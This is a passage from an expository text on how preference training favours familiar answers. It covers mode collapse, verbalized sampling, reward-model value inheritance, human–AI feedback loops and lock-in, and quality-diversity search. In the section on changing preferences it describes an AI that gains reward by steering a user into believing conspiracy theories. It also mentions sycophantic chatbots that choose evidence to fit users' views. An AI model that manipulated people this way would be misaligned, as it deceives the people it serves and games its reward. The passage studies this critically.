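Suppose *b* = 0.5, λ = 0.1, and the base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. The exponent is 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6. Since 0.6⁶ is about 0.047 and 0.4⁶ is about 0.004, the trained model gives the two answers about 92% and 8% of the time. The reward gap that causes this change is 0.5 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.2, the same as in the earlier example. The less familiar answer would need a true value about 0.24 higher than the other's to appear equally often.

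The effect is larger when there are more answers to choose from. If one joke starts at 20% and nine equally good ones share the rest evenly, the same exponent raises the first joke to 94%. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, because the model comes to produce mostly its most common answer, or mode.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more probable answer had the higher helpfulness rating. Using one base model to measure familiarity gave a *b* of about 0.57, and using another gave about 0.65. An answer one standard deviation more probable than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of a higher rating. Across all 28,283 pairs, after adjusting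 for differences in correctness, *b* was between 0.46 and 0.49.

These results show that raters favour probable answers, but two answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. The more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is responding to true value. The estimate of *b* may therefore partly reflect real differences in quality.

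The estimates also can't be put directly into the exponent, because they are based on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 on the first scale corresponds to about 0.0057 on the second. With λ = 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.06 instead of 6.7. Even an exponent of 1.06 could matter for long answers, because their total probabilities often differ by enormous factors. But the 92% in the example is an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate of what happens in a real chatbot.

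A second test by Zhang and colleagues provides weaker evidence. Across four data sets, base models with no preference training gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer in 52% to 62% of pairs. Raters who cared only about quality could produce the same result if base models give better answers higher probabilities. In addition, the preferences in one of the data sets came from an AI model rather than people.

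Mode collapse is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the human text it is meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. The paper also notes that training on preferences tends to reduce variety, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can retain the raters' taste for the conventional, which collecting more preferences doesn't remove.

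### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no new training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. A collapsed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke. When the request is for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, which may resemble the range of jokes the base model would have produced.

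*Verbalized Sampling* compares this request with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. In the scores below, a higher number means the answers differ more in meaning.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, but asking for a plain list achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. Human raters also found the answers with probabilities the most varied, though for jokes the difference was small, at 3.01 out of 4 compared with 2.93 for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. It asked GPT-4o for up to 100 answers to simple questions. A plain request for many answers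 covered 93% of the possible answers, and a request with probabilities covered 87%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. Users who want variety can probably get most of it by asking for a list.

Writing quality held up fairly well. Scores fell by about one point out of 100 for poems and jokes and by nearly three for stories, though more elaborate versions of the method raised the scores for poems. Another language model assigned the scores, and it may rate familiar text more highly, as people do.

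An experiment with mathematics problems avoids that difficulty, because the answers are right or wrong. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 1,000 practice questions by each of several methods, then trained smaller models on them. One of these models averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests before this training. It averaged 26.1% after training on questions requested one at a time, 30.5% with questions from plain lists and 32.7% with questions from lists with probabilities. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions, the two list methods gave almost the same results, 28.2% and 28.6%. Variety was useful in this experiment, whether or not anyone would have preferred the more varied questions.

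Verbalized sampling works around the bias without changing the reward or the trained model, so people who ask an ordinary question still get the familiar answer. If someone asks for five answers and a program picks one with the same reward model, the bias can again decide the result. The method aims to restore the base model's variety, but a base model gives more weight to whatever people wrote about most, so a design that hardly appears in its training text will probably remain rare. Smaller models benefit less, and producing five answers to use one takes more time and computing.

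### Preferences that nobody expressed

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and training it on people's comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the finished reward model keeps some of the values of the language model underneath. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, before anyone compares answers.)

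One of their methods is to have a reward model score every word in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured variations of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

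Christian and colleagues then tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions. They used published lists of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and relationship words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even in versions with no preference training.

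Researchers trained reward models from the Llama and Gemma families with identical settings to see whether more comparisons would remove the difference between them. With about 77,000 comparisons from one data set, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through. With another data set, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two families close together. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A large gap also remained between two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their method preserves more of the original language model.

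This evidence shows that people's comparisons are not the only source of the reward, but it mostly concerns single words, so it doesn't show how different two chatbots would sound in an ordinary conversation. In the first worked example, a reward gap of 0.2 had the same effect whatever caused it. If half of the gap came from the raters and half from pretraining, the familiar share would still reach 88% at a pressure of 10. The raters' half alone would take it to 73%.

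The inherited part may also reinforce familiarity bias. Developers often train a chatbot and its reward model from the same family of language models. If the reward model inherits a preference for whatever its base model finds probable, that preference adds to *b* in the formula for familiarity. The chatbot's most common answers could then become more common even if the raters did not prefer familiar answers.

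Christian and colleagues suggest choosing a base model partly for its values, and think filtering pretraining text may help. More comparisons narrowed the gap in their experiments. But developers choosing between Llama and Gemma are choosing between two sets of values, and neither is neutral. Collecting more comparisons replaces inherited values with the raters' values, including their biases. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human raters with written rules or AI supervision. That could reduce the raters' influence, but an AI supervisor has values from its own pretraining, so developers would need to check those too.

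### When users want the familiar answer

The covariance result applies to good traits as well as bad ones. If accurate answers earn higher rewards, optimisation makes accuracy more common, as it did on the questions where the reward favoured correcting the user. Agreement is welcome when the user is right, so Shapira and colleagues apply their correction only to false beliefs.

Users often need familiar answers. Someone who asks how to spell a word wants the standard spelling, and a nurse who asks how to label a sample wants the form that colleagues will recognise. Familiar wording can also be easier to follow. In these cases the familiar answer has a higher true value, so a correction that removed all reward for familiarity would make the answers worse.

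If two answers are equally good, a person who needs only one loses nothing by getting the familiar one. But always giving the familiar answer reduces variety when many people ask, or when one person asks repeatedly for ideas. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, so each writer could be pleased with the result while readers got less variety.

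A province with good reason to stock one set of spare parts may want a search to return the same conventional pump every time. A team that can build 20 prototypes and hopes to find something better than B needs more varied proposals. If the first 18 are slight variations on B, the team will have used most of its prototypes to follow a preference that may have been as weak as 55 to 45.

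## When search results shape the next round of preferences

A team that builds 18 variations on pump B will probably show them to the engineers and ask which they like best. If the answers set the weights for the next search, a slight preference can grow with each search, in addition to any amplification within a single run.

### How a mild preference compounds

The loop has five steps:

1. The engineers' choices set the objective that guides the search.
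2. The search returns designs that score well on it, so these are mostly what the engineers see.
3. The engineers judge new designs against the ones they are used to seeing.
4. Their judgements of this sample become the next data set.
5. The team refits the objective and searches again.

Suppose 60% of the designs in the first round are conventional, so the odds of a conventional design are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Suppose also that each trip round the loop gives

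new odds = (old odds)^1.5.

This is the earlier formula for familiarity with *b*/λ = 0.5, except that each round now starts from the results of the last one.

| Round | Odds | Conventional designs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 65% |
| 2 | 2.49 | 71% |
| 3 | 3.93 | 80% |
| 5 | 21.7 | 96% |

The engineers' preference for familiar designs is no stronger in round three than in round one, but each later round applies it to a sample that earlier rounds have already skewed. Three rounds have the same effect as a single round with an exponent of about 3.4. Whether the share of conventional designs rises or falls depends only on the starting share, not on which kind of pump is better. If 40% of the first designs had been conventional, the share would have fallen to 35%, 29% and then 20% over the three rounds.

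The calculation assumes that familiarity affects the engineers' judgement, that they see only what the search returns, that new data replace old data, and that nobody measures how the pumps perform. Without the first assumption, the share would stay at 60%. Relaxing the second limits the drift. The share levels off at about 88% if a fifth of the designs the engineers see always come from an archive that is 60% conventional, and at about 67% if half do.

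Performance data can also stop the drift, but the later they arrive, the stronger they must be, because the loop has made the engineers' view more common. At a share of 60%, evidence that cuts the odds of a conventional design by 18% in each round holds the share steady. At 80%, the evidence would have to halve the odds in each round.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the same problem in panels that screen new ideas. A model trained on a panel's past decisions inherits the panel's biases. Training on sales or adoption data instead would break the feedback loop, but rejected ideas, like the pumps the engineers turned down, have no such data.

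The third step can mislead people even when they reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers people who update their beliefs correctly but get their evidence from a chatbot that picks examples to fit what they already think. As a group they get no closer to the truth, but each person becomes more certain of their initial idea.

Real people may change their minds less readily than this. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people interacted repeatedly with AI, and found that their reported beliefs often didn't change. Rounded answers may explain some of this. If the resistance to change is real, it would slow the drift but also make people slower to respond to evidence against their views.

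### A model of lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed that a feedback loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. They tested the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real ChatGPT use.

In the model, many users and one AI all try to estimate the same quantity, such as the efficiency of a pump. Each takes a noisy measurement in every round. Each user also consults the AI, which learns from all the users, and the users don't talk to one another. A user combines the two sources like this:

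combined belief = (*p* × own average + λ₂ × *q* × AI's belief) / (*p* + λ₂ × *q*).

Here *p* is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the user's own measurements, *q* is the precision the AI claims, and λ₂ is how much the user trusts the AI. The AI combines the users' beliefs in the same way, with trust λ₁. Neither lambda is the training penalty from the previous section.

Suppose a user's measurements average 0.6 with a precision of 4, and the AI reports 0.8 with a precision of 60. The user gives the AI's report a trust of 0.1, so it counts with a precision of 6. The user's combined belief is 0.72, with a precision of 10. The AI then learns from this belief as if it were independent evidence, although more than half of it came from the AI. The user makes the same mistake in the next round, so both keep recounting the same evidence.

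What happens next depends on the number of agents *N*, counting the AI. A unit of confidence that leaves the AI reaches each of the *N* − 1 users as λ₂ and comes back from each as λ₁λ₂. It therefore grows on every trip if

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough for lock-in. At 0.11, the recycled confidence grows by 21% every two rounds, or about 14,000-fold in 100 rounds. A user's own evidence grows only 100-fold over the same period, so new measurements soon have almost no effect and early errors persist. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times at each of three settings. When the product was 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0 they still moved towards it, but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value. They also proved that lock-in can occur when trust varies, provided it changes slowly and stays high enough.

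The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because "false" means only that the final belief doesn't exactly equal the truth. The measurement errors in the model are random and independent, so those of 100 users would largely cancel out, and the group might settle very close to the right answer. A prejudice that all the users shared would mislead them on either side of the threshold. (The theorem as printed refers to users' private averages, which always converge on the truth. The proof is about the combined beliefs.)

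The threshold is also easy to pass in theory. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge that AI acquires independently of people both work against lock-in. But trust could also rise over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that stays closely matched to a user's past preferences. In the model, this match builds trust, so the user relies on the assistant more, and the assistant's influence then reinforces those same preferences.

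### A simulation with artificial users

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and stated a view, and the people revised theirs. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

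The agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. In one run they began in two camps that averaged about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The result held across eight runs.

The convergence fits the hypothesis, but the extreme positions may result largely from the agents' instructions, which were to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. The agents also received no new evidence about the topic, so nothing outside the loop could correct them.

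Language models are doubtful substitutes for people in this kind of experiment. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments and then reported their views again. Five of the six models showed no consistent lean in either direction when given people's real starting views, but all six failed to update as people did when they started from views they had generated themselves. This matters for Qiu and colleagues' agents, which had realistic opinions only in the first round. The models in the 2026 study also chose neutral positions too often, which is another reason to suspect that the instructions to Qiu and colleagues' agents produced their extreme positions.

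Groups that include real people may keep more variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of AI agents lost diversity as they revised stories. Mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

### What ChatGPT records show

The third test used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 that looked automated and extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest. They arranged the concepts in a tree, with broad themes near the root and specific ideas at the tips, and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

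To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch containing both. If that branch always holds a fraction *f* of a tree with *T* concepts, the measure is

diversity = 1 + log *f* / log *T*.

In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0 when the two concepts in each pair are identical, 0.5 when they always share a branch of 1,000 concepts, and 1 when they are unrelated.

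The researchers expected diversity to fall over the year. It fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever a new version of a model replaced an old one. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches they could test. Other measures gave less clear results for the last switch, and one showed the opposite.

A further analysis followed the heaviest 1% of users and controlled for language, date, conversation length and other differences. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The main measure fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

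The timing is reasonable evidence that version changes affected what people wrote about, but it doesn't show that the feedback loop was responsible. A new version may be better at some tasks and so attract more of them, even if its developer trained it on no user data. Users may also have moved certain kinds of work between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 records have a four-month gap, and with only three dates, some other event could have coincided with a switch. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

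The measure also records what people mention, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who asks about fewer moral questions this month may not have become more certain of the answers, let alone harder to persuade.

No replication of the WildChat analysis seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Doom Researching* (2026) treats the analysis as only partial support for the hypothesis, because diversity sometimes rose. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), no one has yet studied the full loop, in which people's AI-influenced output trains the next AI.

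Researchers have more evidence about each half of the loop than about the whole. On the human side, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which AI use made writing style more uniform but did not change the core content. On the model side, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended prompts have grown more alike since 2023. That paper measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts, and *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that a common version of this method responds to text length first.

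*The One-Word Census* (2026) also compared 58 models from six developers and found that newer models tended to give more conventional answers. The correlation was weak (−0.27), DeepSeek's models showed no steady trend, and Anthropic's Claude models followed the trend at first but later departed from it. Developers who use similar data and training methods would probably produce similar models even without a feedback loop.

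### Which preferences to honour

The feedback loop described so far is unintended, but a system that learns to maximise approval over time may also have an incentive to change what people approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues examined this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a model in which how a person scores the AI's actions can change, partly because of those actions.

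In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates the theories at −100, but seeing them makes him believe them and rate them at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 in the first step and gains 100 in every later one, so if the interaction lasts at least three steps, it scores highest by converting him. Bob ends up satisfied with an outcome he would have rejected at the start.

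Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Gives no weight to earlier objections, so it permits even more influence |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people's preferences improve, and can still allow harmful influence |
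| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Still rewards tricks that work at once |
| One version of the person, chosen as authoritative | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version, none of which may be worse off than without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that honours initial preferences would keep Bob a believer if he was already one when it learned them, so this choice is less safe than it looks. Retraining may not help, because Bob would state the same preference again. The system could also still influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

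According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots comes closest to following people's later preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

Freezing the objective would keep the search returning B even after the pump engineers had used A and come to like it. Updating it after every round would count approval that the search had produced by showing them little but B. Following endorsed preferences, those that would survive an informed test like the one Brandt proposed, avoids the worst of both problems. But the team still has to decide how much experience of A is enough, and people can adapt to a poor option and endorse it.

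Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule will work everywhere. They point out that people have no such rule but still manage to help friends whose wishes change, and they hope AI systems can make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

### Evidence from recommender systems

Systems that recommend videos, products or news have had this loop for much longer than chatbots have. These recommenders learn from clicks, and people can mostly click only on what the system shows them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites three studies, published between 2009 and 2020, in which feedback made choices more alike or made popular items more popular.

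Findings on echo chambers, where people see mainly views they already hold, are more divided. Qiu and colleagues list experiments, observational studies and simulations that found echo chambers and others that reported the opposite, and systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion. They cite one 2024 experiment, which used automated YouTube accounts, as evidence for both sides.

A recommender adapts to each user, so its feedback loop might drive groups apart, whereas developers mostly train a chatbot on everyone's preferences together, which might draw people towards one view. In Qiu and colleagues' model, personalising the chatbot wouldn't remove the problem, because lock-in can occur with any number of users.

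Limiting how far ahead a recommender plans gives only partial protection. An objective that counts only the next click doesn't reward changing someone's tastes over months, but it does reward clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait, since users who feel cheated click less later. But longer planning also makes slower kinds of influence possible.

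### Evidence from AI use in science

In science, the loop would run through published papers, which shape both the next generation of AI tools and which questions researchers find promising. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that preference training pulls an AI towards familiar answers, including in its scientific hypotheses. The paper predicts, but does not measure, that this effect could compound as AI-assisted papers enter later training data.

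The largest measurement is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, in which Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another 22% less.

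A 2024 version of the paper reports this narrowing in all six disciplines studied and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The researchers checked whether AI use simply followed popular, influential or well-funded topics and found almost no relationship. The 4.63% difference is modest, though, and the scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI. AI tools may also work best where plenty of data already exist, which would concentrate research on established topics without any change in scientists' preferences.

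Other studies found that AI widened the range of research. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes the agents in its subtitle as *Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent, Interpretively Vulnerable*, although earlier work had led people to expect uniformity. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known.

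AlphaFold predicts protein structures, not what biologists would like to study, and it made neglected proteins easier to work on, though Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development was turning to them. A program that predicted the efficiency of unusual pumps might likewise make designs like A easier to work on.

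## Testing an objective for entrenchment and revising it

Better predictions make unusual pumps easier to work on, but a team will still build few of them if its objective rewards conventional designs. The team can take six steps to find out whether that reward is justified.

| Step | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose an outcome measure before the search | Whether the winning pump serves villagers, whatever the engineers think of it | Field visits, sometimes for years |
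| 2. Rerun the search without each preference term | Whether the preference changes the result | Computing time, or extra prototypes |
| 3. Vary each weight until the winner changes | How large an error in the weight would matter | Very little, once the designs have scores |
| 4. Test some designs that the preference term rejects | Whether the search is discarding good designs | Prototypes, many of which may fail |
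| 5. Ask a second panel that includes people affected | Whether anyone besides the engineers holds the preference | Travel, payment and people's time |
| 6. Set a date for asking again | Whether preferences or conditions have changed | Repeating parts of the work |

### Checks that need no new pumps

For the pumps, the outcome measure might be the share still giving water after a year, according to villagers' logs. The team should write down the measure, the date of the check and the smallest difference that would matter. If it waits until the search has returned B, the engineers can pick a measure on which B happens to do well.

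Writing this down early also shows how many pumps the comparison will need. Suppose 80% of pumps of one design would still work after a year, and 60% of the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 80 pumps of each design. If the true figures are 80% and 70%, it needs about 290 of each. With 20 of each, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points or more.

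*Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of Machine Learning from Human Preferences, recommends recording which value each decision favours, which it sacrifices, who benefits and who is harmed. A reward for conventionality favours easy repair over efficiency. It benefits the company that makes pump B and the mechanics who know the pump, and it may harm villages that could have had more water.

The removal test can mislead if two terms reward the same thing. Suppose the objective gives efficiency a weight of 0.5 and gives "familiar parts" and "familiar operation" 0.25 each, and every pump scores the same on both as it did on conventionality. B wins with all three terms in place. If the team removes either familiarity term, the other still has a third of the remaining weight, and B wins again by 0.70 to 0.67. A wins only if the team removes both. A team that tested the terms one at a time could conclude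 that neither matters, so it should also remove related terms together.

Many searches are partly random, so the team should run each version several times before concluding that leaving out the term changed the winner. It can save money by rescoring designs it has already tested, but these came from a search that favoured conventional pumps and may include few unconventional ones.

A V, Shilton and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties*, built a removal test into the search. Experts compare designs on properties that are hard to measure, such as how well the front plate of a spacecraft shield shatters debris. The program fits one statistical model with these comparisons and a control model without them. In each round, it checks which model better predicts held-back results and uses that model to choose the next test. The method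 beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on mathematical test functions and two battery-manufacturing problems, although the researchers simulated the experts' answers.

Like the safeguards for priors, this can correct a mistaken belief about performance but not a mistaken preference term.

Varying the weight takes little effort. The winning pump changes at *w* = 0.3, so a team that has chosen 0.5 would have to be wrong by 0.2 to change the result. The team can compare that margin with the range of weights the engineers gave individually. If their answers run from 0.2 to 0.6, the choice of pump depends on which engineer the team asks, and the remaining steps are worth doing. A wide margin is less reassuring if all the engineers share the same habit.

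### Building designs the search rejected

To find out whether the preference term is excluding good pumps, the team can list the designs that would make the shortlist without the term but not with it, and build a random sample of them. If the engineers chose which to build, they would probably pick the most familiar ones.

The team has to define success beforehand, for instance as giving water on at least as many days as pump B. If a share *p* of the rejected designs would succeed, the chance that *n* random trials all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To bring that chance down to 5%, the team needs

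*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 10%, the chance of seeing no success is 5.2% after 28 trials and 4.7% after 29, so at least 29 trials are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Share of rejected designs that would succeed | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a team needs to try roughly 3/*p* rejected designs, where *p* is the fraction that would succeed. Halving *p* therefore doubles the number of trials needed. If 29 trials all fail, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the rejected designs would succeed, though some still might.

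A team that uses 5 of its 20 prototypes to test rejected designs has only a 41% chance of seeing a success when *p* is 10%. Five failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. With so few trials, the team might do better to build the rejected designs with the highest predicted efficiency. That improves its chance of finding one good pump, but the team won't learn how good the rejected designs are in general.

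A bad pump can also pass the test by luck. If each bad pump has a 2% chance of passing, there is a 44% chance that at least one of 29 will pass, so the team should build and test any successful design again. Even a real success shows only that the search rejected one good pump. To judge the preference as a whole, the team also needs to know how often randomly chosen conventional designs succeed, much as Jia and colleagues ran random reactions with both popular and unpopular amines.

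Failed trials are worth recording too. Khan and colleagues tested what happens when a company keeps only its best results and a program learns an expert's preferences from them. They compared learning from 50 random car designs with learning from 50 winners, each the best of 1,000 random designs. In one version of their program, the learned ranking had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the simulated expert's true ranking when the program learned from random designs, and −0.08 when it learned from winners. Most of their other tests also gave worse results with winners, and they advise companies to log every trial.

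Extra information from the expert helped. When the program was given, in advance, which direction was better on each criterion and where further gains stopped mattering, it found a car scoring 0.803 after learning from ten winners and one scoring 0.806 after learning from ten random designs. The best known score was about 0.816. But the experiment was designed so that this information was correct. If engineers specified that more conventionality is always better, they would be building their own habit into the program.

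### Keeping the best of each kind

Random trials use up prototypes on mediocre designs. A team can get better candidates from search methods that look for variety.

In novelty search, the program rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how close they come to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, score a candidate by its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

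novelty(*x*) = (distance to neighbour 1 + … + distance to neighbour *k*) / *k*.

If a candidate's three nearest neighbors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 away, its novelty is the average distance, 0.3. The program breeds new candidates from the most novel ones and stores those above a novelty threshold in an archive, so later candidates that resemble them score low. The program uses the goal only to check whether a candidate has reached it.

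Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal tended to get stuck in the dead ends. In the harder of two mazes, it succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39 and a search that selected robots at random succeeded in 4. Novelty search and the search that rewarded closeness always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the other about 56,000.

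Other researchers have found the same pattern in harder mazes, though novelty search succeeded less often in them. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved one maze in 85 of 100 runs and another in 48, while a search for the goal never solved either. In the hardest maze in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), novelty search succeeded in 14 of 50 runs and a search for the goal in none.

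These results show that an objective can steer a search away from what it is meant to find. A reward for conventionality could do this to the pump team if every step towards a better mechanism looked odd and worked poorly at first. But Lehman and Stanley built the mazes to be misleading, and many real problems may be less so. They also measured novelty by where the robot ended up, which is what mattered for reaching the goal. They warn that the choice of measure also biases the search.

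Quality-diversity search looks for variety and performance together. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user chooses a measure of performance and one or more features that define the kinds, and divides the features into cells. The program then works as follows:

1. It generates some random designs, puts each one in the cell for its kind, and keeps the best performer in each cell.
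2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a changed copy of the design in it.
3. It measures the copy and finds the cell for its kind.
4. It keeps the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the design already there.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until time runs out.

Suppose the pump team measures performance by efficiency and divides conventionality into four equal bands. A goes in the lowest band, C in the third and B in the highest. All three survive because they never compete with one another. Conventionality determines a pump's band but earns it no reward. The best pumps in these three bands score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, from least to most conventional, so the engineers can see how much efficiency they would lose by choosing a more familiar pump. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that people can choose from such a collection afterwards without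 having written all their preferences into the objective.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives three standard measures of these searches. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a design, here 75%. The QD score is the total performance of all stored designs, here 2.2, and maximum fitness is the best single performance, here 0.9. A pump that fits the empty cell may still be possible, since the search may have failed to find one.

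Mouret and Clune report, from data they call preliminary, that the best design MAP-Elites finds is often better than the best from other methods, because a good design of one kind can start as a variation on a design of another kind.

### How the bias can return

Someone still has to define the kinds. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a program that learns them from people. It shows a person three designs and asks which of the last two is more like the first. It then arranges the designs on a map so that similar ones lie close together, by reducing

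error = max(0, *m* + distance to the similar design − distance to the other design).

The error is zero when the other design is at least a margin *m* farther away than the similar one. MAP-Elites uses the map to define its cells, and the program presents new questions as better designs appear.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, where the true kinds were the positions its tip could reach. The search reached a QD score of 72.5 out of 100, compared with 74.8 when the program was given the true kinds and 53.0 for the best method that learned kinds without feedback. It scored 54.5 when it learned the kinds only once, at the start. But these scores count every design found during the search. The designs left in the final archive scored 56.4 rather than 72.5, so the program had found many good designs and then dropped them. The answers it received were also perfectly consistent,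 because the researchers calculated them from the true positions.

In a test with an image generator, people preferred the varied images to the ones that best matched the prompt by 58% to 32%, and the rest couldn't decide. The answers to the similarity questions in this test came from a model trained on human judgements. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another method of this kind and reports that the method's results were more diverse by people's own standards.

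People's own standards may be the problem. Engineers who know conventional pumps well might divide them into nine kinds, with different handles and spouts, and put everything else into a tenth kind called "unusual". Suppose the search keeps the most efficient design of each kind and finds three new mechanisms with efficiencies of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. It keeps only the first of these, along with nine conventional pumps that might all score 0.6. Coverage is 100% because every kind is filled, but nine of the ten designs are of kinds the engineers already knew.

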